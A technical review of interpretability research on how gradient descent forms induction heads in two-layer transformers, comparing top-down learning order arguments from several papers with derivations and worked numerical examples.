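# Which induction-head component gradient descent learns first in two-layer transformers

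## The three parts of an induction head and what "learned first" can mean

An induction head is a circuit in a transformer that continues repeated patterns. When a text contains "A B" and later comes to another "A", the circuit raises the predicted probability that "B" comes next. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) described it in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* after analyzing very small transformers with two attention layers and little else. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) linked it to in-context learning, the improvement in a model's predictions as the preceding text gets longer. They reported that the heads form in the same short stretch of training in which that ability jumps. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that the mechanism becomes more complex in larger models. The theory of how the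 circuit forms has mostly been limited to two-layer models.

The circuit has three parts that training must get right. Researchers disagree about which part gradient descent learns first, partly because they disagree about what "first" and "learned" mean.

A language model splits text into tokens, which may be words, pieces of words or single characters. It represents each token by a vector of *d* numbers, called the token's embedding, and many models add a positional embedding that marks the token's place in the sequence. Each layer reads these vectors and adds its output to them. At each position, the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all layers so far is called the residual stream.

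Attention moves information between positions. An attention head computes a query at the current position and a key at that position and every earlier one. The dot product of the query with each key gives a score. Softmax exponentiates the scores and divides each result by their sum, giving weights that add up to one. The head then averages the positions' value vectors with those weights, multiplies the result by an output matrix and adds it to the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues stress that two parts of this computation are separable: the queries and keys determine where information comes from, and the values and output matrix determine what information moves and how it affects the destination position.

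The model scores its final vector against the output embedding of every token in the vocabulary, and another softmax turns these scores into probabilities. The cross-entropy loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token. Gradient descent computes how the loss changes with each weight and moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss.

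### One sequence, step by step

In the sequence "c a b d a", the last token, a, appeared earlier followed by b, so the right continuation is b.

The previous-token head sits in the first layer. At each position it puts its attention on the position just before and copies that token forward. (The first position has only itself to attend to.) The residual stream then holds this:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
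|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | c | a | b | d | a |
| Copy from the previous-token head | c | c | a | b | d |

The matching memory is the second layer's key-query matrix. At position 5 it compares the current token, a, with the copies in the bottom row. Only position 3 has a copy of a, so the attention goes there. The output memory is the second layer's output matrix. It takes the token at position 3, which is b, and raises the score for predicting b.

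Olsson and colleagues define an induction head by its behaviour on random repeated tokens. The head must attend to the tokens that followed earlier occurrences of the current one (prefix matching) and raise the score of whatever it attends to (copying). Copying depends only on the output memory, while prefix matching requires both the previous-token head and the matching memory. This matters when trying to determine separately when each of those two is learned.

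The job takes two layers because attention compares what one position holds with what another holds. Before any attention has run, position 3 holds b and a position marker, with no record that an a came before. Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) point out in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* that b and the second a start with no shared information. The first layer supplies this shared information.

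A single layer can do the induction heads task only if it is very large. Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*, proved that on inputs of length *n* the product of its number of heads, embedding dimension and bits of precision must grow at least in proportion to *n*. Two layers need only a constant number of heads, a constant dimension and a precision that grows like log *n*. The proof uses a communication problem in which Alice holds *k* bits, Bob holds an index, and Bob must name the bit at that index after a single message from Alice. No scheme can guarantee this with a message shorter than *k* bits. The transformer's input interleaves Alice's bits with markers that encode Bob's index. A one-layer transformer's attention at the last position splits into sums that Alice can compute alone and sums that Bob can compute alone,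 so Alice can send her sums and Bob can finish the calculation. The length of her message is proportional to the product of heads, dimension and precision, so that product must grow at least in proportion to *k*, which is about half the length of the input.

*Birth of a Transformer* (Bietti, Cabannes and colleagues, 2023) also found the gap between one-layer and two-layer transformers in training. It used synthetic text in which the same token always follows a given trigger token within a sequence, but a new one follows it in the next sequence. After the first occurrence, two-layer models predicted over 99% of these following tokens correctly when the triggers were the same in every sequence, and 95% when the triggers varied. One-layer models predicted about 55% correctly.

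### Weight matrices as associative memories

Bietti and colleagues give each of the three parts an exact form by treating a weight matrix as an associative memory. To store the pair "input *u*, output *v*", add the outer product $v u^\top$ to the matrix. A matrix that stores many pairs is then a weighted sum,

$$W = \sum_{i,j} \alpha_{ij}\, v_j u_i^\top ,$$

and computing $v_j^\top W u_i$ reads back the strength $\alpha_{ij}$ of a pair. The reading is clean when the input vectors have length one and are orthogonal to each other, and likewise the output vectors. Random vectors come close to this at no cost. If each of the *d* entries is a Gaussian draw with variance 1/*d*, every vector has length about 1, and the dot product of two different vectors has a size of about $1/\sqrt{d}$. In most of Bietti and colleagues' experiments *d* is 128, which makes the interference between two vectors about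 0.09.

Multiplying an embedding by a random matrix gives a vector of about the same length that is nearly orthogonal to the original, so it can serve as a second label for the token. After the first layer, position 3 in the example holds b's embedding plus the relabelled copy of a. The residual stream therefore represents "a is at this position" and "a was at the previous position" as different directions.

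This allows a stripped-down transformer. Bietti and colleagues leave the embeddings and the relabelling matrices at their random starting values, set the query matrices to the identity, and train three attention matrices (plus, in some runs, a feed-forward layer for ordinary statistics about which token follows which). The circuit works if each of the three matrices stores the right pairs. The first, $W_K^1$, is the previous-token head, which pairs each position with the one before it:

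$$W_K^1 = \sum_{t=2}^{T} p_t\, p_{t-1}^\top .$$

Here $p_t$ is the embedding of position *t*, and *T* is the sequence length. The matching memory $W_K^2$ pairs a trigger with the relabelled copy of itself that the first layer writes. If $w_E(k)$ is the input embedding of token *k*, that copy is $\tilde w_1(k) = W_O^1 W_V^1 w_E(k)$. With *Q* as the set of possible triggers, the matching memory is

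$$W_K^2 = \sum_{k \in Q} w_E(k)\,\tilde w_1(k)^\top .$$

The output memory $W_O^2$ pairs the second layer's relabelled version of a token, $\tilde w_2(k) = W_V^2 w_E(k)$, with the prediction of that token:

$$W_O^2 = \sum_{k=1}^{N} w_U(k)\,\tilde w_2(k)^\top .$$

In this last formula, $w_U(k)$ is the output embedding of token *k*, and *N* is the vocabulary size.

These formulas specify which pairs the matrices store, but not how strongly. In the five-token example, a score of 1 for the match and 0 elsewhere gives position 3 a softmax weight of only $e/(e+4)$, about 0.40. Multiplying $W_K^2$ by ten raises the weight above 0.999.

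Gradient descent produces sums of outer products without any prompting. For one matrix *W* between fixed embeddings, Bietti and colleagues derive the gradient of the population loss, meaning the loss averaged over the whole data distribution:

$$\nabla L(W) = \sum_{k=1}^{N} \mathbb{E}_z\bigl[(\hat p_W(k \mid z) - p(k \mid z))\, w_U(k)\, w_E(z)^\top\bigr] .$$

Each step moves against this gradient, so it strengthens the pair "*z*, then *k*" wherever the model's probability $\hat p_W$ for *k* is still below the true probability *p*. This describes most of how a single matrix learns. In the full circuit, the question of order arises because each matrix affects the loss only in combination with others that may be untrained.

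An ordinary transformer has more to learn than this model does. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) count five computations: attending to the previous token, copying it forward, routing the right pieces of the residual stream into the second head, matching, and copying to the output. They group these into three subcircuits that correspond fairly well to the previous-token head, the matching memory and the output memory, though their first-layer subcircuit also has to learn the copying step, which Bietti and colleagues' fixed random matrices provide from the start.

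### Three meanings of order

Two of the three parts, the output memory and the matching memory, are in the second layer, so "second layer first" and "output memory first" are different claims. If the model learns the output memory, then the previous-token head, then the matching memory, the output memory comes first but the second layer is completed last. If it learns the matching memory, then the output memory, then the previous-token head, the second layer is completed first but the output memory comes second. Only one of the six possible orders makes both claims true: output memory, matching memory, previous-token head. This is the top-down order, which Bietti and colleagues argue for. In a bottom-up order, the previous-token head comes before both second-layer parts. An experiment that treats the second layer as one block can distinguish top-down from bottom-up but cannot show which second-layer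 part was learned first.

"First" also has several senses. It can mean that the model learns one part before the others under joint training, which updates every part at every step. It can mean that one part must be present before gradient descent can learn another. Or it can describe staged training, in which a researcher trains one matrix or layer at a time in a chosen order.

*Training Dynamics of Transformers on Unbounded Inputs* (Han and Ghoshdastidar, 2026) shows an order in time, a dependence and a training schedule in a simpler problem, where a transformer with a single attention layer must decide whether a word contains a particular symbol. When attention and output were trained jointly on an alphabet of 50 symbols, the output weights came first in time. They began to single out the target while attention hardly moved. Attention started to shift at about step 31 and had nearly settled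 by step 127. The paper also proves that attention depends on the output weights, because the attention gradient carries no information about the target until those weights distinguish it. If attention starts out uniform, with equal weight on every position, and takes one gradient step before the output is trained, then for at least one target symbol no output layer can bring the error close to zero. By contrast, a schedule of one output step, then one attention step, then output training until convergence provably learns the task for every target.

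These results are not interchangeable. If a schedule works, its order is sufficient, but other orders might work too, and joint training might follow none of them. Bietti and colleagues, for example, proved that three successive gradient steps, beginning with the output memory, can build an induction head. Muşat and colleagues point out that such staged algorithms had left the dynamics of standard training unexplained.

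Dependence between parts doesn't always produce a clear gap in when they are learned, either. In another of Han and Ghoshdastidar's tasks, based on how often "ab" and "ba" occur in a string, the output starts learning first but leads only briefly. Attention then grows as fast as the output and reaches its final level sooner. Which one was learned first therefore depends on whether we compare when learning starts or when it finishes. A gap can also appear between parts that don't depend on each other, just because one has a larger gradient.

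Whether one part can be learned before another also depends on the model's size and starting weights. When the word had to contain both of two symbols, Han and Ghoshdastidar used four heads and random output weights. Attention trained alone reached 94% accuracy, compared with 93% for a version of their schedule with more attention steps and 99% for joint training. They suspect that the random output weights of some heads happened to favour a target symbol from the start. So a finding that one part cannot be learned before another may not hold for a wider network or a different initialisation.

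### Yardsticks for "learned"

Someone also has to decide when a part counts as learned, and the literature uses several yardsticks.

Bietti and colleagues use a recall probe. For each pair that a matrix should store, they feed in the input and check whether the intended output gets the highest score. Recall is the share of pairs that pass. Because it depends only on the ranking of outputs, a matrix that stores every pair at a thousandth of its final strength can score 100%.

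Muşat and colleagues use a reduced model with one parameter for each part, and they say a part has "emerged" when its parameter first reaches 1/2. This threshold measures the part's strength, but it doesn't mark when the part starts to work. With 20 visible positions, an attention parameter of 1/2 raises the weight on the correct position from 0.05 to only 0.08.

Attention scores are measured by running the model and recording where its heads attend. Singh and colleagues measure "induction strength", the attention on the correct earlier label minus the attention on the incorrect one. *Gaussian Match-and-Copy* (2026) tracks one score for previous-token attention and others for induction attention. Such scores need no special architecture, but they have two weaknesses as evidence about learning order. They don't measure the output memory, and the second-layer score depends on the first layer.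 While the previous-token head is untrained, each position mixes information from all the tokens up to that point, so even a perfect matching memory has little to match. Its score can stay low until the previous-token head forms, and then both scores rise together. *Gaussian Match-and-Copy* reports such a simultaneous rise, but the matching memory could have been learned well before it.

The coarsest measure is a drop in the loss or a jump in accuracy. It shows when the whole circuit begins to work, but not which part was missing. In the earlier example "c a b d a", if the output memory is perfect but attention is still uniform, each position gets a weight of 0.2, so a, which occurs twice, gets 0.4 and b gets 0.2. The model wrongly predicts a, even though the output memory's recall is 100%.

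Training progress can also look different when measured by loss than by accuracy. Han and Ghoshdastidar tried a version of Bietti and colleagues' task with the first attention layer fixed, so that each position already attended to its predecessor. After one output step followed by one attention step, test accuracy was 100%, but the training loss was still 3.20. Guessing evenly among 50 tokens gives a loss of about 3.91, so the loss had fallen less than a fifth of the way from there to zero.

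The same thing can happen between two parts of one circuit. In the invented four-token run below, the output memory stores all four pairs at once, weakly at first and then more strongly, while the matching memory stores a few pairs at a time, each at nearly full strength.

| Step | Output memory, recall | Output memory, mean strength | Matching memory, recall | Matching memory, mean strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
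| 100 | 100% | 0.05 | 25% | 0.20 |
| 200 | 100% | 0.30 | 75% | 0.60 |
| 300 | 100% | 0.70 | 100% | 0.90 |

If "learned" means full recall, the output memory is learned first, by a margin of 200 steps. If it means a mean strength above 1/2, the matching memory is learned first, by a margin of 100 steps. If the previous-token head is still untrained at step 300, the loss will have barely changed by then, and anyone watching only the loss will date both memories later than they would under either definition.

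## Gradient steps from the output layer down

Bietti and colleagues support the top-down order with experiments and a calculation. The calculation starts with all three trained matrices at zero and takes one gradient step on the output memory, then one on the matching memory, then one on the previous-token head. Those steps are enough to store the pairs that make up an induction head. In the formulas, the gradient of each attention matrix contains the strengths of the memories that come after it in the circuit, which suggests why learning might start near the output.

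### The task and a simpler version of it

Each token in Bietti and colleagues' synthetic text is a single character. Each sequence has a few trigger characters, and the tokens that follow them are chosen anew for each sequence. After any other character, the next one is sampled using character-pair frequencies from a small Shakespeare collection with 65 distinct characters. A model can therefore learn from the whole training set that "u" tends to follow "q", but it has to use the current sequence to predict what follows a trigger.

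The calculation uses a simpler version of the task, in which each sequence has one trigger and all tokens come from uniform distributions over a vocabulary of size *N*. The sequence has length *T* and ends at the trigger's second occurrence. The loss counts only the prediction of the next token, which should be the one that followed the trigger the first time.

Bietti and colleagues also leave out the feed-forward layer. They expect it to learn ordinary character pairs quickly in practice, so that most of the remaining loss would come from the triggers. Because the embeddings and value matrices stay fixed, the model doesn't have to learn representations, and each trained matrix has a known target. The calculation assumes unlimited data and a dimension *d* large enough to treat different embeddings as orthogonal.

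### The output memory under uniform attention

The main tool is a formula (the paper's Lemma 2) for a matrix *W* that receives a mixed input *x* and has to predict a label *y*. A gradient step moves *W* in the direction

$$-\nabla L = \sum_{k} p_k\, w_U(k)\,(\mu_k - \hat\mu_k)^\top .$$

Here $p_k$ is the share of examples with label *k*, $\mu_k$ is the average input among those examples, and $\hat\mu_k$ is the average input weighted by the probability that the model currently gives to *k*. When *W* is zero and the labels are uniform, the model gives every label probability 1/*N*, so $\hat\mu_k$ is just the overall average input $\bar\mu$. One step of size $\eta$ then produces

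$$W = \frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} w_U(k)\,(\mu_k - \bar\mu)^\top .$$

For each label, the step stores how inputs with that label differ from the average input. Anything equally common under all labels cancels. Bietti and colleagues give an example in which the input is a token's embedding plus the embedding of a random position. The task is to name the token. The positional part is the same on average for every token, so it cancels. After one step, the matrix gives the right token a score of about $\eta/N$, whatever the position.

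The same thing happens in the transformer. While both key-query matrices are zero, attention is uniform, and the output memory receives a plain average over all *T* positions. Suppose the label is b. Then b is certain to be somewhere in the context, since it followed the trigger the first time. Every other position is as random as before. Averaged over many sequences, inputs with label b therefore contain more b than usual, by about one position in *T*. After its step, the output memory has the scores

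$$w_U(k)^\top W_O^2 W_V^2\, w_E(j) \approx \begin{cases} \eta/(NT) & \text{if } j = k,\\ O\!\left(\eta/(N^2T)\right) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The notation $O(\cdot)$ means "at most a constant multiple of".

With *N* = 10,000 and *T* = 20, the correct score is $\eta$/200,000, so a step size of 200,000 would bring it to 1. The memory would then have perfect recall, but the model could still hardly do the task. Uniform attention gives each position a weight of 0.05, so the right token gains 0.05 in its final score, and so does any other token that occurs once. The trigger occurs twice and gains 0.10. The right token's probability rises only from 1 in 10,000 to about 1.05 in 10,000. A bigger step wouldn't help, because it would mostly raise the probability of the trigger.

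Bietti and colleagues checked this step on finite data, with 65 characters, sequences of 256 tokens and five random triggers. They estimated the averages from batches of 8,192 tokens. A few batches were enough to learn the right associations, and doing so became easier as the dimension increased.

The step also links the relabelled copy of b to the prediction of b in the output memory, which is unwanted. This happens because each position holds its own token and, from the first layer, a relabelled average of all tokens so far, which includes the label b from the position where it first appears. The unwanted link has strength $\eta\tau/(NT)$, where $\tau$ is the expected sum of 1/*t* from the first appearance of b to the end. For *T* = 256, $\tau$ is about 0.98, so the unwanted link is almost as strong as the wanted one.

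This would be a serious problem in a finished induction head, because the position after the trigger holds b plus a relabelled copy of the trigger, and the output memory would raise the scores of both by nearly the same amount. Bietti and colleagues suggest that further training may correct this once attention is focused on the right tokens. For the next step, they avoid the problem by simplifying the architecture so that the second layer uses only the original embeddings as queries and values, and only the first layer's output as keys.

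### The matching memory and the running average

The paper's Lemma 4 gives the gradient of the matching memory while that matrix is zero. A gradient step moves it in the direction

$$\sum_{k=1}^{N}\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\bigl(\mathbb{1}\{y=k\}-\hat p(k)\bigr)\,\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T} \bigl(w_U(k)^\top W_O^2W_V^2\,x_t\bigr)\,(x_t-\bar x)\,x_T^\top\Bigr].$$

The term $\mathbb{1}\{y=k\}-\hat p(k)$ is the prediction error for token *k*. The next bracket measures how strongly the output memory turns position *t* into a prediction of *k*. The step would store the product $(x_t-\bar x)\,x_T^\top$, which pairs the key's deviation from the mean at position *t* with the query at the last position.

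If the output memory is zero, the middle bracket is zero everywhere and the matching memory doesn't move, because shifting attention between positions can't improve a prediction when no position affects the output. After the output memory's step, the bracket is about $\alpha = \eta/(NT)$ at positions that hold *k* and about zero elsewhere. The gradient then strengthens the match between the current query and the keys of positions that hold the right answer.

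Before the previous-token head exists, each position holds only an average of the tokens up to that point, but this average still gives such a key enough information about the trigger. For example, if *T* = 20, with the trigger at position 9 and its output at position 10, the trigger makes up 1/10 of the average at position 10. Its share is zero at positions 1 to 8, falls from 1/9 at position 9 to 1/19 at position 19, and is 2/20 at position 20, where the trigger occurs again. The mean share over all 20 positions is about 0.046, so the share at position 10 is about 0.054 above the mean.

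The output token is also in the average at position 10, but it varies from sequence to sequence for the same trigger, so its effect spreads over the whole vocabulary. What accumulates is the pair "trigger, relabelled copy of the same trigger", which is exactly what the matching memory should store. Let $m_{ij}$ be the score that the matching memory gives to a relabelled copy of token *i* when the current token is *j*. Bietti and colleagues obtain

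$$m_{ij} \approx \alpha\cdot\frac{\eta}{NT}\times\begin{cases} \Omega(1/T) + O(T/N) & \text{if } i = j,\\ O(T/N) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The notation $\Omega(1/T)$ means "at least a constant multiple of 1/*T*". In the example, the signal of 0.054 is close to 1/*T* = 0.05. The factor $\alpha$ in front is the output memory's score, so the gradient here is weak when the output memory is weak.

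### How large the vocabulary has to be

The term *T*/*N* is roughly how often the right answer appears elsewhere in the context by chance. The output memory treats those positions like the one after the trigger, although their keys have no special connection to the trigger.

With *N* = 10,000 and *T* = 20, the chance term is 0.002, about 25 times smaller than the signal. The experiments in the same paper use *N* = 65 and *T* = 256, so *T*/*N* is 3.9, 1/*T* is 0.0039, and the bound on the noise is about 1,000 times the signal. This argument for the signal being larger than the noise works only when *N* is well above *T*², which is 65,536 for a context of 256. With a vocabulary of 50,000, it applies only to contexts much shorter than about 220 tokens.

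Bietti and colleagues call the bound crude and say that a much finer one is possible. The gradient contains a difference between two averages, one over sequences with label *k* and one over all sequences. Ordinary positions hold *k* equally often in both, so most of the chance term should cancel, but the bound adds the sizes of the two averages instead of subtracting. The need for a huge vocabulary therefore seems to come from the proof method. Still, the calculation doesn't cover the setting of their experiments, which also use Shakespeare frequencies, several triggers and many training steps. The experiments can match the learning order it predicts without confirming its estimates.

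The matching memory's step also stores links between positions. These leftovers can be more serious, though Bietti and colleagues set them aside as spurious. In *From Shortcut to Induction Head*, Kawata, Song and colleagues (2025), including Bietti, analysed when such links dominate. Their one-layer model receives each token together with the token before it, so it needs no previous-token head. They take one gradient step on the value matrix, which serves as the output memory, and then one on the key-query matrix.

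Each training sequence has as many filler tokens before the first trigger as between that trigger's output and the second trigger. The answer is therefore always in the middle, and the model can find it by position alone. After the two steps, the key-query matrix contains both the induction match and a link from the last position to the middle. If all sequences have the same length, the match and the link are equally strong for a single trigger. If lengths vary, the link splits into many weaker ones, while the match keeps building up.

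Kawata and colleagues measure this with the ratio of the strongest positional link to the sum of all such links. The ratio is 1 when every gap has three filler tokens, and about 0.27 when the number of filler tokens is equally likely to be anything from three to eight. They prove that the model learns a true induction rule when the ratio is below one threshold and relies on position when it is above a second one. Both thresholds are inversely proportional to the number of triggers. So even when the model learns the output memory before the matching memory, the data determine whether it learns induction or relies on position.

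Their proof also covers finite training sets, which the original calculation doesn't. With the other quantities fixed, the number of sequences the proof requires for the value step grows like *N*⁵. In their experiments with this model, 8,192 sequences were enough to show the switch from position to matching. They leave open how the steps would interact if a real first layer had to learn to supply the previous token.

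### The previous-token head

After the gradient step on the matching memory, the second layer attends more to positions that contain traces of the trigger. In the 20-token example, every position from 9 onward contains some, so attention is weighted toward the trigger and everything after it. The model therefore still tends to predict the wrong token, often the trigger itself. To fix this, the first layer has to concentrate the trace at position 10.

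For this step, Bietti and colleagues let the first layer choose where to attend by position only. They also replace the second layer's softmax by a straight-line approximation around uniform attention. Their Lemma 5 then gives a gradient made of terms of the following form, where $\Phi_1$ is the first layer's relabelling $W_O^1W_V^1$:

$$\frac1t\;\bigl(w_U(k)^\top W_O^2W_V^2\,x_t\bigr)\;\bigl((\Phi_1x_s)^\top W_K^2\,x_T\bigr)\;(p_s-\bar p_{1:t})\,p_t^\top .$$

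The bracketed factor containing $W_O^2$ is about $\alpha$ if position *t* holds the right answer. The one containing $W_K^2$ is about $\alpha'$, the matching memory's score, if position *s* holds the trigger. Both are therefore large when the trigger is at *s* and the answer is at *t*. Since the answer comes right after the first trigger, the average over sequences favours *s* = *t* − 1, and the gradient step stores an association that makes position *t* attend to position *t* − 1.

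Let $\rho_t$ be the probability that the first trigger is at position *t* − 1. The step then gives the link from position *t* to position *s* a score of about

$$\frac{\eta\alpha\alpha'}{t}\cdot\frac{T-1}{T^2}\times\begin{cases} \rho_t\,(1-1/t) + O(1/N) & \text{if } s = t-1,\\ -\rho_t/t + O(1/N) & \text{for any other } s \le t.\end{cases}$$

In the simplified data, the first trigger is equally likely to be at any of the *T* − 1 earlier positions. The correct score is then about $\eta\alpha\alpha'(1-1/t)/(T^2t)$.

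The factor 1/*t* comes from uniform attention, which gives each position visible from position *t* a weight of 1/*t*. A small change in one attention score therefore moves little weight when *t* is large. In a context of 256, the score learned at position 2 is about 64 times the score learned at position 256. The recall curves that Bietti and colleagues measured during training also show early positions ahead of late ones.

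The calculation treats the model's predictions as uniform over the vocabulary. This is reasonable while $\alpha$ is small, because then no token's probability can move far from 1/*N*. The justification given, that the model is usually wrong at this stage, is not sufficient. A model that confidently predicts the trigger is also usually wrong, and its errors would give a different gradient.

In a long context, the straight-line approximation is often still reasonable despite the strong matching memory that the finished circuit needs. Suppose $\alpha'$ is 10 and the first trigger is at position 128 of 256. Before the previous-token head forms, the trigger makes up only 1/128 of the average at that position, so the position's attention score is 0.08 and attention stays almost uniform. After the head forms, position 129 holds a full copy of the trigger and scores 10, so it gets about 99% of the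 attention. If the trigger is at position 2, however, that position scores 5 before the head forms, and the approximation is poor.

The table gives the step size, calculated from the formulas, that would bring each matrix's correct score to 1 if the scores it depends on were already 1. The values for the two attention matrices assume an output token halfway through the sequence.

| Matrix | Correct score after its step | *N* = 10,000, *T* = 20 | *N* = 65, *T* = 256 |
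|---|---|---|---|
| Output memory | $\eta/(NT)$ | 200,000 | 16,640 |
| Matching memory | about $\eta\alpha/(NT^2)$ | 3.7 million | 3.3 million |
| Previous-token head | $\eta\alpha\alpha'(1-1/t)/(T^2t)$ | 4,400 | 8.5 million |

The last column is only indicative, since the proof's noise bounds are too weak there.

With a large vocabulary and a short context, the previous-token head needs by far the smallest step. Each pair in the output memory or the matching memory belongs to one token, which is the label or the trigger in only one sequence out of *N*. The rule "attend to the position before" is the same for all tokens, so sequences with different tokens all help train it. The previous-token head comes last in this calculation because its gradient contains both $\alpha$ and $\alpha'$, even though its task can be the easiest of the three. With a vocabulary of 65 characters and a context of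 256 positions, it also needs the largest step.

### An order fixed in advance

According to the informal Theorem 3 in *Birth of a Transformer*, these three steps, taken from the top down, are enough to learn the induction head in the simplified setup. This doesn't show that joint training follows the same order, because Bietti and colleagues choose which matrix to update at each step.

The gradient formulas add to the theorem by showing why other training orders would fail. In the simplified architecture, the matching memory has zero gradient while the output memory is zero, and the previous-token head has zero gradient while either of the others is zero. If all three matrices start at exactly zero and each gets one step, any other order would leave at least one at zero. If all three trained jointly from zero, the output memory would move at step 1, the matching memory from step 2 and the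 previous-token head from step 3. But a lead of one or two steps could be undetectable in a run of thousands of steps. The calculation gives the gradients near the start and does not show how fast each matrix grows after that.

Han and Ghoshdastidar note the same limitation for their one-layer model. Under joint training, attention and the output weights finish converging at the same time, which their analysis of separate stages can't explain.

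The order also depends on how the first layer can affect the prediction. In the simplified architecture, it can help only by changing the second layer's keys, so its error signal passes through both second-layer memories. In an ordinary transformer, the first layer's output also reaches the final prediction directly through the residual stream. *How Do Transformers Learn to Associate Tokens* (Im, Oh and colleagues, 2026) analyses such a model with all weights training together from small values, and describes training one component at a time as non-standard. Early in training, the final output matrix grows in proportion to $\eta$, the value matrices to $\eta^2$ and the key-query matrices to $\eta^4$, with the same formulas in every layer. This supports the view that outputs are learned before attention, but not that the second layer's attention is learned before the first's. The theorem concerns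 word associations in natural text, so it doesn't establish the order for an induction head.

### The same steps with relative positions

The scores are weak at late positions partly because Bietti and colleagues give every position its own embedding, so the previous-token head has to learn each pair, such as "from 2 to 1" and "from 3 to 2", separately. *Rethinking Associative Memory Mechanism in Induction Head* (Wang and Sato, 2025) repeats the calculation with a relative encoding, which marks how far back a token is from the current one.

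They kept the same order and took one step per matrix. The results for the output memory and the matching memory stay the same. The previous-token head changes, because the first layer's queries now contain only the current token, while its keys contain a token and its distance. The matrix therefore has to link each token *v* to the vector $r_{-1}$, which means "one position back":

$$W_K^1 = \sum_{v} w_E(v)\, r_{-1}^\top .$$

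The sum runs over the possible triggers. After the step, each link's score depends on the average of 1/*t* over the positions where the output may appear. It no longer depends on the position where the model uses the link, so the head attends to the previous token equally strongly early and late in a sequence.

With absolute positions, training learns a separate link from *t* to *t* − 1 for each position, shared across sequences with different tokens, whereas with relative positions it learns a separate link for each token, shared across all positions. Wang and Sato's derivation therefore appears to leave a factor of one over the vocabulary size in the score, which their stated theorem omits. The score would still be independent of position, but it would be smaller for a large vocabulary.

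This also means the previous-token head doesn't work for a token that never appeared in training, because that token has no link to $r_{-1}$. Wang and Sato point out that a model with absolute positions can still attend to the previous token in that case, because its links don't involve token identity.

They also compared the two encodings in trained two-layer transformers. After training on sequences of 256 tokens, the relative model stored over 90% of the intended first-layer pairs, while the absolute model lacked most of those beyond position 128. If a trigger first appears that late, the absolute model can fail to connect it to its output. In another test, they trained on 128 tokens and evaluated on 256. The absolute model's attention score fell from 0.55 over the first 128 positions to 0.20 over the full length, and its accuracy fell from 83% to 79%. The relative model's attention score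 barely changed, from 0.95 to 0.93, and its accuracy rose from 87% to 90%.

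## Training all three parts at once in a three-parameter model

Bietti and colleagues fix the order of their three steps in advance, whereas Muşat and colleagues train all three parts together. On their task, three numbers are enough to describe how an induction head grows in a model with two attention layers and an output layer. Although no order is imposed, the numbers grow in top-down order, first the one for the output memory, then the one for the matching memory, and then the one for the previous-token head.

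### The item-label task

Each sequence contains *N* item-label pairs, followed by a query that repeats one of the items. (In the previous section, *N* was the vocabulary size.) After "a x, b y, c z, b", the model should output y. Items and labels are new random vectors in every sequence, so memorizing pairs doesn't help.

Each item also has a random position vector, and its label has the same vector with the two halves swapped. The first layer can learn this swap, which makes each label attend to its own item. The query has no position vector. The loss is the squared distance between the model's output and the correct label.

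The network has two attention layers with one head each, followed by a linear output layer. Each attention layer has no value matrix and uses a single matrix in place of separate key and query matrices. It appends its result to the existing vector instead of adding it, which keeps the original token and the retrieved one separate. Random relabelling serves the same purpose in Bietti and colleagues' model.

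Muşat and colleagues arrived at this design by training an ordinary two-layer attention-only transformer on eight pairs per sequence. After 300 steps, a single diagonal pattern dominated each of its three matrices, and together the three patterns formed an induction head.

### From thousands of weights to three

If the vectors have *D* entries, the simplified network has $28D^2$ weights, or 28,672 when *D* is 32. Muşat and colleagues prove that training moves the weights in only 19 directions, however large *D* and *N* are. The theorem assumes that all weights start at zero, that each step uses the population loss, and that rotating the data vectors leaves their distribution unchanged.

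The proof rotates every item and label by the same orthogonal matrix *R*. This leaves the distribution unchanged, so the average gradient is unchanged too. The rotation also turns any gradient block *G* that links two content vectors into $R^\top G R$, so *G* must equal $R^\top G R$ for every *R*, which is true only of multiples of the identity. Blocks that link content to position must be zero, because flipping the sign of all content vectors would negate them. Blocks that link two positions can contain the identity and the half-swap. If the weights have this form, so does the gradient, and zero weights have this form, so training that starts from zero preserves it. The form has 3 free parameters in the first layer, 12 in the second and 4 in the output.

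In a run with 16 pairs, only three of the 19 numbers became large. They are the three parts of an induction head:

- $\alpha$ makes each label attend to its item (the previous-token head).
- $\beta$ makes the query attend to positions into which the first layer has copied the same item (the matching memory).
- $\gamma$ turns the attended token into the output (the output memory).

Muşat and colleagues then repeated the run with the other 16 numbers held at zero. The three curves and the loss looked much the same, and the induction head formed slightly earlier. It therefore didn't need the other 16 numbers to form, at least on this task.

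### How the loss reaches each number

The proof about learning order keeps only the parameters $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$, all starting at zero. It makes four more simplifications. Training follows the gradient continuously, so one unit of time corresponds to one step at a learning rate of 1. All item, label and position vectors are orthogonal and have length one. The query always refers to the last pair. No position may attend to itself, which is unusual in transformers but makes the algebra easier.

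Only two attention weights then matter. Let *a* be the weight that the last label gives to its own item in the first layer, and let *w* be the weight that the query gives to that label in the second:

$$a = \frac{e^{\alpha}}{e^{\alpha}+2N-2}, \qquad w = \frac{e^{\beta a}}{e^{\beta a}+2N-1}.$$

The output contains the right label with strength $\gamma w$. It also contains each of the other $2N-1$ vectors with strength $\gamma(1-w)/(2N-1)$. The loss is therefore

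$$\mathcal{L} = (1-\gamma w)^2 + \frac{\gamma^2(1-w)^2}{2N-1}.$$

The downhill slope for a number is the rate at which the loss falls when that number increases, and under continuous training it is also the number's speed. The chain rule gives

$$-\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \beta} = \gamma\, a\, E, \qquad -\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \alpha} = \gamma\,\beta\, a(1-a)\, E,$$

$$E = 2w(1-w)\Bigl[1-\gamma w+\frac{\gamma(1-w)}{2N-1}\Bigr].$$

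Both slopes contain the same factor *E*, which is positive at the start. The slope for $\beta$ also contains the factor $\gamma$, and the slope for $\alpha$ contains both $\gamma$ and $\beta$. Bietti and colleagues' gradients have the same structure because, in both cases, a part can't improve the prediction until the later parts use its output.

The slope for $\beta$ also contains *a*, so the matching memory depends on the first layer too. But *a* is never zero, because of the same kind of running average that gives Bietti and colleagues' matching memory its first signal. When $\alpha = 0$, the last label attends evenly to the $2N-1$ positions before it, so its position receives a $1/(2N-1)$ share of its own item.

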